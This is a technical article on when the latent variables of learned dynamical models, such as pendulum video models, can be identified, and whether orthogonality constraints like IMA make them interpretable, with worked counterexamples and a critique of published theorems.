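# Identifiability of latent variables in learned dynamical models, and whether orthogonality makes them interpretable

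## What it means to identify a latent variable

A learned dynamical model compresses observations of a changing system into a few hidden numbers, called latent variables, and predicts how they will change. People who build such models often also want each latent variable to correspond to something real in the system, so that a scientist or engineer can interpret the model's state. Identifiability theory studies when the data are sufficient to guarantee that correspondence. One popular proposal for achieving it is to make the latent variables orthogonal, meaning perpendicular in some sense.

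*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses video of a pendulum at 128 × 128 pixels in three colour channels, or 49,152 numbers per frame. Two numbers are enough to describe the pendulum, the angle of the arm and its angular velocity. A single frame shows the angle but not which way the arm is moving. *Identify then Realize* (2026) notes that position q alone cannot distinguish the state (q, p) from (q, −p), where p is momentum, because the arm passes through each position in both directions. Models therefore take short stacks of frames as input, and Chen and colleagues use two consecutive frames.

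The true latent variables are denoted z. For a pendulum, z₁ is the angle and z₂ the angular velocity. The transition T is the rule, possibly random, that produces the next z from the current one. For a frictionless pendulum and a short time step Δt, T adds z₂Δt to the angle and subtracts k·sin(z₁)Δt from the velocity, where k is gravity divided by the length of the arm. The mixing function g turns latents into observations, x = g(z), where x is the stack of frames. The model is trained only on x. It learns an encoder, which maps x to an estimate ẑ, and a transition for ẑ. Usually it also learns a decoder that maps ẑ back to x, though joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no decoder and predict only the next ẑ.

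Suppose a model has learned ẑ = h(z) instead of the true latent variable z, where h is any invertible function. If its decoder undoes h and then applies the true mixing function g, and its transition undoes h, takes one true step and applies h again, its predicted frames will match those of the true model at every future time. The two models therefore have the same prediction error, however long the test video is. Only a restriction on the mixing functions, transitions or latent distributions the model may use can rule out h.

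### Grades of identifiability

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the textbook definition, under which a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of observations. In their counterexample, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can determine μ and σ separately. The problem lies in the model rather than the estimation method, so a better optimizer would not help either.

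Latent variables can be identified only up to some ambiguity, because a video does not determine the order in which a network lists its latents or the units it uses. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) therefore defines identifiability up to a stated ambiguity. A class of models, each a pair of a mixing function and a latent distribution, is identifiable up to that ambiguity if any two models in the class that yield the same distribution of x differ only by that ambiguity. The guarantee assumes that there is infinite data and that the true process belongs to the class.

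A guarantee is more useful when it leaves less ambiguity. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual grades of guarantee with an electrical circuit whose factors are ambient temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The table adds a row for rotations and a column for what each grade gives a user.

| Grade | What the encoder returns | Circuit example | What a user can do |
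|---|---|---|---|
| Component-wise, linear rescaling | Each factor times a constant, in some order | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) | Match latents to factors, vary one at a time, compare sizes of changes |
| Component-wise, nonlinear rescaling | An invertible function of one factor each | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) | Tell which factor moved and hold the rest fixed, but not trust distances |
| Linear | An invertible matrix times the factors, plus a constant | Every latent blends all four | Recover a factor with a linear readout fitted to a few labelled examples |
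| Up to rotation | An orthogonal matrix times the factors (rotations and reflections) | Blends again, but lengths and angles survive | The same, and also compare distances between states |

Two of the grades each preserve something the other loses, so the grades have no single order from weakest to strongest. Linear identifiability (the third row) mixes the factors but preserves linear dynamics. If the true transition is a matrix, the learned one has the same eigenvalues, so a model of small pendulum swings gets the frequency and damping right even though none of its latents is the angle. Component-wise identifiability with nonlinear rescaling isolates the angle but distorts the equation that governs it.

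Recovering the state as a whole is a weaker result than all four, since h can be any smooth, invertible map. The main theorem of *Identify then Realize* starts with a guarantee of this kind, assuming that the dynamics are smooth, that histories of observations determine the state, and that the latent space has the same dimension as the true one. This is enough for forecasting, but it does not give any individual latent a meaning.

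These differences show up in an experiment in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which uses images of two pendulums, each in its own image channel, and plots the learned latents against the true angles. An existing method, CITRIS, separates the two pendulums, but each latent is a curved function of its angle. The paper's own method, SPEED-AE, straightens the curves. A third method, SINDyAE, recovers one angle up to a linear function, but its other latent matches neither angle, and this happened in all ten runs. The suggested explanation is that the pendulums move identically apart from a constant phase, so the model may use one latent for the common motion and the other for how the two pendulums relate. That would be a sensible way to compress the images, but the two latents would not correspond to the two angles.

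Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, trained a small model on video of a real pendulum without reconstructing any frames. Its two-dimensional latent space closely matches, up to a rotation and a reflection, a polar plot of the pendulum's true state in which direction from the centre gives the angle and distance from the centre gives the velocity plus a constant. Each axis of the latent space therefore mixes angle and velocity, and recovering either requires finding the centre and converting to polar coordinates.

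### Two Gaussians turned by 45 degrees

The simplest failure needs no neural network. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1), and suppose a model returns

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₁ minus half the variance of z₂, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old pair. A decoder that first rotates ẑ back by 45 degrees will reproduce the data perfectly. Yet each learned latent has a correlation of 0.71, in absolute value, with both true factors, so the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a common recovery score, is also 0.71.

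Rotating standard Gaussian latents by any angle leaves their distribution unchanged, so a model with rotated latents can fit the data equally well. Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. It matters for modern models because many of them assume Gaussian latents by default, including variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode data into a noisy latent code and reconstruct the data from it. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) makes the same observation about normalizing flows with a standard normal prior, which are invertible networks trained by exact likelihood. In its experiments, the features learned by ordinary flows differed between training runs.

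Linear independent component analysis (ICA) can recover independent factors from a linear mixture, up to order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces this to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, by which two linear blends of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both blends is Gaussian. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are uniform on a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, so ẑ₂ has to be zero when ẑ₁ is at its maximum. The blends are uncorrelated but dependent, so ICA, which searches for independence, will reject them.

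Knowing the dynamics does not always identify the latent variables either. For small swings, in suitable units, the angle changes at a rate equal to the velocity and the velocity at a rate equal to minus the angle. If the sign of the second blend is flipped, so that ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, then ẑ₁ changes at rate ẑ₂ and ẑ₂ at rate −ẑ₁, so the blended latents obey the same equation as the originals. Here ẑ₁ is the angle the arm will have an eighth of a period later. If random pushes make the angle and velocity Gaussian, the two descriptions have the same distribution, dynamics and fit to the video, and only knowledge of the mixing function could distinguish them.

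### Why independence fails once the mixing is nonlinear

Nonlinear ICA is the problem of recovering independent latent variables from a nonlinear mixture of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that, without further restrictions, this problem has infinitely many solutions, which differ by far more than the order and scale of the latents. Their proof uses a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s.

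1. Start from observations x₁ and x₂, each some blend of the true factors z₁ and z₂.
2. Let y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of the data with a smaller first observation. This is a rank between 0 and 1, and its distribution is uniform.
3. Let y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the rank of the second observation among data points with the same first observation. Whatever the value of x₁, this rank is uniform between 0 and 1. Its distribution does not depend on x₁, so y₂ is independent of y₁.
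4. Run the steps backwards. From y₁ one gets x₁, and from x₁ and y₂ one gets x₂. A decoder can therefore rebuild the data exactly.

The result is two independent latents that reconstruct the observations perfectly, but y₁ is only the observation x₁ on a new scale. If independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could be taken as one of the independent components, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

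Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent waiting times, both exponential with mean 1, and the observations are their sum and their difference. For a given total wait, z₁ is equally likely to take any value from zero to that total. Step 3 therefore gives y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂), the first wait as a fraction of the total, while y₁ is a rescaled version of the total. The total and the fraction are independent and together determine the observations, but they are not the original waiting times. Linear ICA would have recovered the waiting times from these data, because the mixing is linear and neither factor is Gaussian. The total and the fraction are an alternative solution only if the decoder can be nonlinear.

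There are many more such answers. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that applying almost any transformation to the observations before step 2 gives a different independent pair, and that one can then reshape each latent to have any distribution, including that of the true factor. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction yields independent outputs even when the true factors are dependent. So finding that a model's latents are statistically independent is no evidence that they are the right ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the general procedure for constructing these counterexamples as a generalization of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization.

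The construction treats every observation as a separate draw and ignores the order of the frames. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that in a time series, true components that evolve independently are also independent across time lags, which adds many more constraints. A pendulum's angle and velocity do not meet this condition, because each affects how the other changes.

### The impossibility theorem

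Machine-learning researchers mostly know the problem from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018). A representation is disentangled when each learned latent tracks one true factor. Suppose there are at least two latents, whose density factorizes as p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…, so that they are continuous and independent. Locatello and colleagues prove that there are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the latent space to itself for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every output of f depends on every input almost everywhere.

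The proof uses the same idea as the 45-degree example. It converts each latent to its rank, which is uniformly distributed, and then converts the ranks to standard Gaussians. It multiplies these by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, then undoes the first two conversions. The original latents need not be Gaussian, because the matrix is applied only after they have been converted. The paper builds a family of suitable matrices from one adjustable number, α. In two dimensions, α ≈ 0.146 gives the 45-degree blends, up to order and sign.

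Suppose a representation is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. Another model, with factors f(z), fits the data equally well, and the same representation is completely entangled with respect to those factors. A learner that sees only samples of x cannot tell which model generated them.

The theorem concerns learners that have no labels and do not use time order or actions. It covers only independent latents, although Locatello and colleagues expect, in a footnote, a similar result for dependent ones. Most importantly, it puts no restriction on the decoder. The entangled twin needs a decoder that first undoes f and then applies g, so good grounds for excluding such decoders would also rule out the twin. Locatello and colleagues write that unsupervised disentanglement may be feasible in practice, given the right inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) in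 both the model and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats that the theorem holds even with infinite data, but that it does not account for structure that real generative processes may have. The proof in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) does not contradict the theorem, because it changes the assumptions by restricting the derivatives of the mixing function, though Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer present it as a challenge to the impossibility claim.

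### Four meanings of "orthogonal"

Much confusion in this area comes from one word with at least four uses.

- *Uncorrelated latents.* The covariance of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ is zero. This is a statement about the distribution of the latents and does not involve the decoder.
- *Perpendicular weight or basis vectors.* In a linear decoder x = Wẑ, the columns of W are at right angles. Principal component analysis (PCA) has this property, and its components are uncorrelated as well.
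- *An orthogonal Jacobian.* The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the observations with respect to the latents, and each column shows what one latent changes. Its columns are perpendicular at every point, so a nudge to one latent moves the pixels in a direction at right angles to the effect of any other. Gresele and colleagues proposed this restriction under the name independent mechanism analysis (IMA). For a linear decoder it coincides with the previous sense.
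- *An orthogonal matrix as leftover ambiguity.* The learned latents equal Uz for some unknown rotation or reflection U. Here "orthogonal" describes what training failed to settle, and "identified up to an orthogonal transformation" means that nobody knows where the axes point.

The 45-degree example shows how these senses differ. The turned latents are still uncorrelated, so the first sense does not exclude them, and the turn itself is orthogonal in the fourth sense. The second and third senses exclude the turned latents only in some cases. If the true decoder is linear with perpendicular columns w₁ and w₂, the turned model has columns (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2, whose inner product is half the difference between the squared lengths of w₁ and w₂. Requiring perpendicular columns therefore rules out the turned model unless both factors affect the pixels equally strongly.

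A further complication is that, with a nonlinear decoder, orthogonal effects alone do not determine the latent variables. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field, which can be described in Cartesian coordinates (x, y) or polar coordinates (r, θ). The Cartesian axes are perpendicular, and so are the polar directions, since a step outward from the centre is at right angles to a step around it. Both descriptions therefore have orthogonal Jacobians, yet each is an entangled version of the other. To choose between them, Simon and colleagues also require either statistical independence (positions spread evenly over the field favour Cartesian coordinates) or that every combination of factor values can occur.

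### True, causal and interpretable factors

A true factor is a variable in the process that generated the data. In a simulation, the programmer decides what these variables are, but in the physical world there is usually a choice. Chen and colleagues remark that kinetic and potential energy could replace angle and velocity as the state variables of a pendulum. This is almost right, but the energies are the same whichever side the arm is on and whichever way it is moving. The circuit of Joshi and colleagues also allows a choice. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom, and a model that keeps just temperature and current loses no information. Which description is appropriate depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

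Galperin and Köthe distinguish structural identifiability, where the learned features reproduce the factors of the true process, from statistical identifiability, where repeated training always arrives at the same features. They aim for the second, weaker property because the true process behind natural data is unknown. This is a reasonable aim, though a model can meet it by learning the same wrong mixture of the true factors every time.

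A causal factor is one that somebody can intervene on separately. Angle and velocity qualify at the moment of release, because a person can hold the arm at any angle and release it with any push. Total energy does not qualify, because changing it requires changing the angle or the velocity. Likewise, no one can change the voltage in the circuit while holding current and resistance fixed, although a voltmeter can measure it. Simon and colleagues drop the causal requirement. Their example is hair length and gender in photographs of faces, which are clearly distinct concepts and statistically related, but have no well-defined causal link.

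A factor is interpretable if a person can recognize and use it, which depends on the person as well as the model. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) reports pendulum models whose first latent correlates with cos 2θ, where θ is the angle from rest. A physicist can make sense of this quantity, but it has the same value at θ and −θ, so it does not show which side the arm is on. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) compares its latents with those from the method of Chen and colleagues and reports that the latter jump abruptly during a video in which the arm moves smoothly. Latents that jump can still determine the state and support good forecasts, so the jumps mainly make them harder to interpret. In both papers, the evidence for readability here comes from plots, not from tests with readers.

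A latent variable can also be easy to describe without matching a true factor. For small swings, the first of the 45-degree blends is the angle an eighth of a period from now, but it still mixes the two factors that the model was supposed to separate.

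## What proofs say about orthogonality constraints

Two classical linear methods show how far orthogonality can identify the latents. Both assume that the observations are a matrix times the latents, x = Wz.

Principal component analysis (PCA) assumes that the columns of W are perpendicular and of unit length, and that the latents are uncorrelated. The columns of W are then eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of x, which is WΛWᵀ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the latents' variances. If all the variances differ, each unit eigenvector is unique up to sign, so PCA recovers the latents up to order and sign. If two variances are equal, every direction in the plane of those two latents is an eigenvector, so PCA cannot distinguish the latents from rotated blends of them. For example, the 45-degree blends of two latents with variances of 4 and 1 have a covariance of 1.5, which violates the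 assumption that latents are uncorrelated, but if the variances are equal, the blends are uncorrelated too. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) lists unequal variances as a condition of its PCA theorem.

Linear ICA drops the requirement that the columns of W be perpendicular and allows any invertible W. It can first rescale the data so that their covariance matrix is the identity, which leaves only an unknown rotation. The variances are then all equal and can't identify that rotation, so ICA looks for the axes along which the latents are fully independent. Two Gaussian latents would leave the 45-degree ambiguity in place, so ICA allows at most one Gaussian latent.

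PCA and ICA both combine a geometric condition on the mixing with a statistical condition on the latents, but PCA assumes more about the mixing and ICA more about the latents. The nonlinear identifiability theorems also combine these two kinds of condition, and most of the disagreement about them is over how far the statistical condition can be weakened.

### The orthogonal Jacobian and the IMA contrast

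Gresele and colleagues motivate IMA with a cocktail party, where microphones record several speakers at once. Each speaker affects the recordings through their position in the room, and nobody has tuned one speaker's position to another's. They express this lack of tuning as the orthogonal Jacobian condition, which requires the columns Jᵢ = ∂g/∂zᵢ to be perpendicular to each other at every z.

The IMA contrast measures how far a mixing function is from meeting this condition at a point:

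c(g, z) = Σᵢ log ‖Jᵢ(z)‖ − log |det J(z)|

The first term is the log volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the columns. The second is the log volume of the slanted box that the columns span. By Hadamard's inequality, the slanted box is never larger, so the contrast is zero if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. With two latents, the contrast equals −log sin φ, where φ is the angle between the columns. This is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.35 at 45 degrees and 1.75 at 10 degrees. Averaging the contrast over the latent distribution gives C_IMA, which a training objective can penalize. For images, which have far more pixels than latents, *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) replaces the second term with ½ log det(JᵀJ).

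Reordering the latents or rescaling each one, even nonlinearly, leaves the contrast unchanged. Component-wise identifiability allows exactly these ambiguities, so a correct model's choice of units never increases the penalty.

Gresele and colleagues prove that the contrast excludes Darmois's construction, which turns observations into independent ranks, whenever at least two observed variables are dependent. In that construction, the first observation depends only on the first rank, the second on the first two, and so on, so the Jacobian is triangular. If its columns were also perpendicular, the Jacobian would have to be diagonal, because it is invertible. Each observation would then depend on a single rank, and the observations would be independent, contrary to the assumption.

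The two waiting times from the previous section illustrate this. The observations are their sum and difference, so the Jacobian of the true mixing has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The alternative latents are the total t and the fraction u, which give observations t and t(2u − 1). The Jacobian of this mixing has columns (1, 2u − 1) and (0, 2t), which are perpendicular only when u = ½. Its average IMA contrast is about 0.13, compared with zero for the true waiting times, so a modeller who trusted the IMA condition could tell the two pairs of latents apart.

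The second family of false solutions, used in the impossibility theorem, comes from converting the latents to Gaussians, rotating them, and converting them back. Gresele and colleagues have a narrower result for this family. They prove that the rotation raises the contrast if the true mixing is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles, and if the rotation moves the axis of some non-Gaussian latent so that it no longer lies along any coordinate axis.

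Ghosh and colleagues argue that latents are likely to have nearly perpendicular effects if the directions of those effects are random. If each of d latents acts on m observed variables along a direction drawn independently and uniformly at random, the linear map has a contrast of at most δ with probability at least 1 − exp(2 log d − κ(m − 1)δ²/d²), where κ is a constant. They extend the argument to nonlinear maps assembled from linear pieces. For a frame of 49,152 numbers, the angle between two random directions typically differs from a right angle by about a quarter of a degree. The weak point is the assumption of randomness, because two latents that move the same object change the same pixels, and there is no reason to expect their effects to be random relative to each other.

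IMA rules out two known families of false solutions, but it may not rule out all of them. Ghosh and colleagues call the identifiability of IMA an open question, and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) notes that there is still no comprehensive account of what IMA identifies.

### Conformal maps and the larger orthogonal class

Conformal maps are the best-understood case. At each point, a conformal map acts as a rotation followed by a uniform stretch, so the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and equally long. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, prove that with three or more independent latents, at most one of them Gaussian, a conformal mixing is identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale. The densities must also be reasonably smooth, which excludes only pathological cases.

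The proof relies on a theorem of Liouville. In three or more dimensions, every conformal map has the form

g(z) = b + αA(z − a)/|z − a|^ε,

where A is an orthogonal matrix, a and b are fixed points, α is a number, and ε is 0 or 2. The map is therefore either a rotation with a change of scale and a shift, or the same thing combined with an inversion, which swaps the inside and outside of a sphere. A condition on the derivative at each point thus determines the whole function up to a few numbers, a property mathematicians call rigidity. In two dimensions conformal maps are far more plentiful. Buchholz and colleagues still prove identifiability there, but they require each latent to fill a bounded interval with a density that stays away from zero and infinity.

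Orthogonal maps allow the columns of the Jacobian to differ in length, so they form a much larger class than conformal maps. For example, splitting six latents into three pairs and applying a different two-dimensional conformal map to each pair gives an orthogonal map of all six. For this class, Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker, local result. They assume that the mixing function changes smoothly over time, is fully known at the start, and is always known near the edges of the latent domain. If it also remains orthogonal throughout, the distribution of the data determines the rest of it at every later time.

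With general nonlinear mixing, the data don't determine the latents, even if the edges of the latent cube are known. One can pick a point inside the cube and stir the latents around it, turning inner circles further than outer ones. This preserves a uniform distribution and leaves the edges untouched, so neither the data nor the known edges reveal it. Orthogonality rules out all such stirring. For a mixing that stretches the axes by randomly drawn amounts and then rotates them, Buchholz and colleagues show that, with probability one, this holds even when the edges are unknown.

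The local theorem does not rule out isolated false solutions that no smooth deformation connects to the true one. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that orthogonal maps are identifiable for "typical" pairs of mixing function and distribution, but they do not define "typical". Four years later, the survey *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reports that orthogonality alone is not known to give full identifiability.

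The table counts how many equations each class imposes on the Jacobian at a point when there are three latents and three observations.

| Mixing functions | Equations per point | Identifiable with independent latents? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 5 | Yes, if at most one latent is Gaussian |
| Orthogonal | 3 | Locally; the general question is open |
| Volume-preserving | 1 | No, not even locally |
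| Any smooth invertible map | 0 | No |

The row on volume-preserving maps comes from another theorem by Buchholz and colleagues, who construct false solutions even when the latent distribution is known. Such maps never compress or expand the latent space, but they can stir it like a fluid.

### The polar example

The IMA condition alone cannot distinguish Cartesian from polar coordinates for a ball's position, because both satisfy it exactly. With x and y as latents, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the IMA contrast is 0. With r and θ as latents, where x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ, the Jacobian's columns are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ). Their lengths are 1 and r, and the determinant is r, so the contrast is log 1 + log r − log r = 0.

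If the ball's positions are spread evenly, independence breaks the tie, in favour of x and y on a square field and of r and θ on a round one. But now let x and y be independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density, in polar coordinates, is

(1/2π) · r e^(−r²/2),

which is a function of r times a constant function of θ. So r and θ are independent too. Two models have orthogonal Jacobians, independent latents and the same distribution of observations, yet x and y each depend on both r and θ.

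The ambiguity is worse in three dimensions. An isotropic Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so the north pole of a spherical coordinate system can point in any direction, and each choice gives another set of independent, orthogonal latents. Buchholz and colleagues prove that every smooth distribution with this rotational symmetry has such solutions.

Requiring that at most one latent be Gaussian does not guarantee identifiability, because orthogonality permits any rescaling of each latent. A modeller can replace Gaussian latents x and y with their ranks, which are uniform, and use a mixing function that first converts them back to Gaussians. Buchholz and colleagues therefore point out that for orthogonal maps one has to exclude Gaussian observations, not just Gaussian latents.

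A condition on the edges of the latent domain excludes polar coordinates. At r = 0 the column for θ has length zero, because all directions meet at the centre, and θ = 0 and θ = 2π describe the same point. The map is therefore smooth and invertible on the open rectangle of latent values, but not when the edges are included. Buchholz and colleagues give this failure as one reason not to treat their symmetric examples as a general obstacle. Their other reason is that such distributions are very special. The condition matters even for conformal maps in the plane. Replacing r with log r as the latent variable gives both polar columns length r, so the map becomes conformal. The two-dimensional theorem excludes this case because log r has no lower bound.

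### The theorems of Simon and colleagues

Simon and colleagues claim to prove the general result that Buchholz and colleagues left open, and extend it to dependent latents. Their two propositions assume an orthogonal Jacobian and conclude that the latents are identifiable up to their order and a nonlinear rescaling of each.

- *Proposition 1* assumes independent latents, at most one of them Gaussian. The latents may be unbounded.
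- *Proposition 2* allows dependent latents, provided that they are bounded and that every combination of their values can occur. Suitable rescaling of each latent must turn the set of possible values into a box.

The mixing function must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, so its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. It must stay smooth and invertible up to the edges of the box. Finally, the class of models must show "no purely joint variation".

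At each data point, two models of the same data each supply a set of perpendicular directions, one for each latent. An orthogonal matrix R relates the two sets. If R only reorders the directions or flips their signs, the models agree at that point on what the separate factors are. Wherever the derivatives of R with respect to each single latent are zero at every order, the condition requires the mixed derivatives, taken with respect to several latents, to be zero too.

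The proof then works inwards from the edges of the box.

1. Rescale the latents of both models so that each set fills the box [0, 1]^d. The map h from one box to the other has a Jacobian of the form (diagonal matrix) × R × (diagonal matrix).
2. Since h is smooth and invertible up to the edges, it sends faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
3. On a face, one latent is constant. Moving within that face in one model means moving within a face in the other, so the constant latent of the second model does not respond to any latent that varies in the first. This pins one column of R, which must have a single entry of ±1 and zeros elsewhere.
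4. An edge belongs to d − 1 faces at once, which pins d − 1 columns. The last column is perpendicular to the others, so it has no freedom left. R is then a reordering with sign flips, and because it varies smoothly it cannot jump from one reordering to another along the edge.
5. All d kinds of edge meet at a corner. There, every derivative of R with respect to any single latent is zero.
6. The condition on joint variation now makes all mixed derivatives zero as well. Since R is analytic, it is constant near the corner and therefore everywhere. Each latent of one model depends on exactly one latent of the other.

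For Proposition 1, this argument can leave one constant rotation undetermined. The proof rules it out as in linear ICA, since rotating independent latents makes them dependent unless several are Gaussian.

### How much the added assumptions carry

Steps 1 to 5 soundly show that orthogonality, together with good behaviour at the edges of the box, fixes the latents on those edges. Only step 6 extends this result to the interior, and a small example shows how much that step depends on the joint-variation condition.

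Consider a ball on a square field, with x and y each between 0 and 1, and define

w = y + 0.1 cos(πx) sin(2πy).

Lines of constant w run across the field and meet the left and right sides at right angles. The bottom and top edges are the lines w = 0 and w = 1. A second set of curves crosses all these lines at right angles, and each curve is labeled by the point v where it leaves the bottom edge. The pair (v, w) therefore has an orthogonal Jacobian by construction. Both coordinates run from 0 to 1, every combination occurs, and the coordinates do not degenerate at the edges. Yet w depends on both of the ball's coordinates. When the ball crosses the field along y = 0.25, w falls from 0.35 to 0.15.

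So (x, y) and (v, w) both have orthogonal Jacobians and full support, and both fit any distribution of positions that covers the field. Proposition 2 is therefore false without the joint-variation condition. The condition excludes this pair because, near the corner at the origin, the lines of constant w tilt by an amount roughly proportional to xy, which is zero along both edges and appears only when x and y vary together. But the condition applies to the pair of models and doesn't determine which of the two to discard.

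Steps 1 to 5 show that any two models that meet the other assumptions reach the corner with all their single-latent derivatives equal to zero. The joint-variation condition then implies that the models agree up to order and scale. Conversely, if two models agree up to order and scale, R is constant and the condition holds trivially. Given the other assumptions, the condition is therefore equivalent to the conclusion. Simon and colleagues defend it by arguing that an effect belonging to several factors jointly, but to none individually, would be "a mechanism with no owner". That may be a reasonable way to define a factor, but checking the condition on a trained model requires already having the alternative model for comparison. The paper's abstract omits the condition and mentions only orthogonality and the requirement that all combinations occur.

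The ball example does not refute a version of Proposition 1 without the condition, because v and w are dependent when the ball's positions are spread evenly. Orthogonality and independence together may still suffice in typical cases, as Buchholz and colleagues conjectured. The published proof does not establish this, because it uses the same step 6.

Proposition 1's requirement of good behaviour at the edges is also stronger than it sounds, because it applies after each latent has been converted to its rank. The observations must therefore remain bounded even when the latents do not. Pixel values are bounded, but the two exponential waiting times are not, so the theorem does not cover them, although linear ICA recovers them. The theorem also excludes Gaussian observations, so the polar example does not contradict it, because neither description in that example is covered.

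Full support is easier to interpret. Simon and colleagues use the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated, although a heated room on a mountain breaks the pattern. The assumption can hold if one factor only makes some values of another likelier, but it fails if one factor determines another, because some combinations then never occur. The combinations must occur in the distribution that produced the data, so a heated mountain room that is possible but never photographed does not help. Even if the learned latents fill a box, the true ones may not, as the ball example shows.

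Simon and colleagues say that orthogonality defines what counts as a factor and is not a property to verify in a given dataset. On that reading, the theorem shows that at most one set of latents in the class meets the definition, but not that these latents are the variables a physicist would choose. The impossibility theorem still holds. Simon and colleagues exclude its entangled twins by restricting the decoder, the edges and the class as a whole, but each twin still fits the data as well as its disentangled counterpart. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) takes a similar view of what defines a factor, but treats orthogonality as one of a wider family of criteria based on how factors act on observations.

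### A pendulum in two frames

None of these theorems uses time, but their assumptions may still fit the pendulum video. A model's two input frames show the arm at angle θ₁ and then at angle θ₂. Suppose a small turn of the arm changes the pixels by the same amount at every angle.

If the latents are the angle in the first frame and the velocity, changing the angle alters both frames, while changing the velocity alters only the second. The two columns of the Jacobian are then 45 degrees apart, however short the interval between frames, and the local contrast is 0.35, so this textbook description of the state violates the IMA condition. If the angle is instead measured halfway between the frames, the velocity has equal and opposite effects on the two frames, and the columns are perpendicular. The pair (θ₁, θ₂) is also orthogonal, since each angle affects only its own frame.

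Orthogonality alone cannot distinguish the last two descriptions, because they differ by a 45-degree rotation once the velocity is in suitable units. Successive angles are strongly correlated, but under random pushes the halfway angle and the velocity are nearly uncorrelated and have different variances in those units. Among linear blends, these statistics favour the halfway angle and the velocity, for the same reason that PCA can find the axes of an ellipse.

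The pendulum's angle and velocity do not have full support if its energy has an upper limit. The arm can then reach its largest angle only with zero velocity, so the possible states of a small swing fill an ellipse rather than a rectangle. Amplitude and phase can take any combination of values, but their effects on the pixels are not perpendicular in general, and phase is undefined when the amplitude is zero. Proposition 2 therefore applies to neither pair of variables.

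With only two latents, reaching zero contrast is also weak evidence, because every smooth data surface has orthogonal coordinates, at least locally. One can draw a family of curves on the surface, add the curves that cross them at right angles, and use the two families as coordinates. With d latents, perpendicular columns impose d(d − 1)/2 conditions on d coordinate functions. With four or more latents, there are more conditions than functions, and a generic data surface has no orthogonal coordinates, even locally.

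### Why VAEs drift towards orthogonality

VAEs often produce partly disentangled latents without an explicit orthogonality penalty. A common explanation is that their prior makes the latents independent. Simon and colleagues object that normalizing flows have the same prior and the same pressure towards independence, but do not generally disentangle their latents. They attribute the difference to the noise that a VAE's encoder adds to each latent.

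For each input, the encoder outputs a mean code and a separate noise variance for each latent. The noise therefore has a diagonal covariance matrix, which keeps the amount of computation low. Noise makes the reconstruction worse, especially along directions in which the decoder is sensitive, but the training loss also penalizes codes that are too precise. The loss is therefore lowest when the noise is small in those sensitive directions and larger in the others.

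Near a given code, one can treat the decoder as linear with Jacobian J. Let s² be the variance that the model assigns to reconstruction errors. If the encoder could use any covariance matrix, the best choice would be the inverse of

M = I + JᵀJ/s².

Restricted to diagonal matrices, the best it can do is to give latent i the variance 1/Mᵢᵢ. The restriction raises the loss by

½(Σᵢ log Mᵢᵢ − log det M).

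This cost is never negative, by Hadamard's inequality, and it is zero only when M is diagonal, which happens when the columns of J are perpendicular. Training can therefore lower the loss by rotating the latents so that the decoder's sensitive directions line up with the latent axes. As s² approaches zero, the cost approaches the local IMA contrast, so a VAE with very small noise behaves much like a model trained with an IMA penalty.

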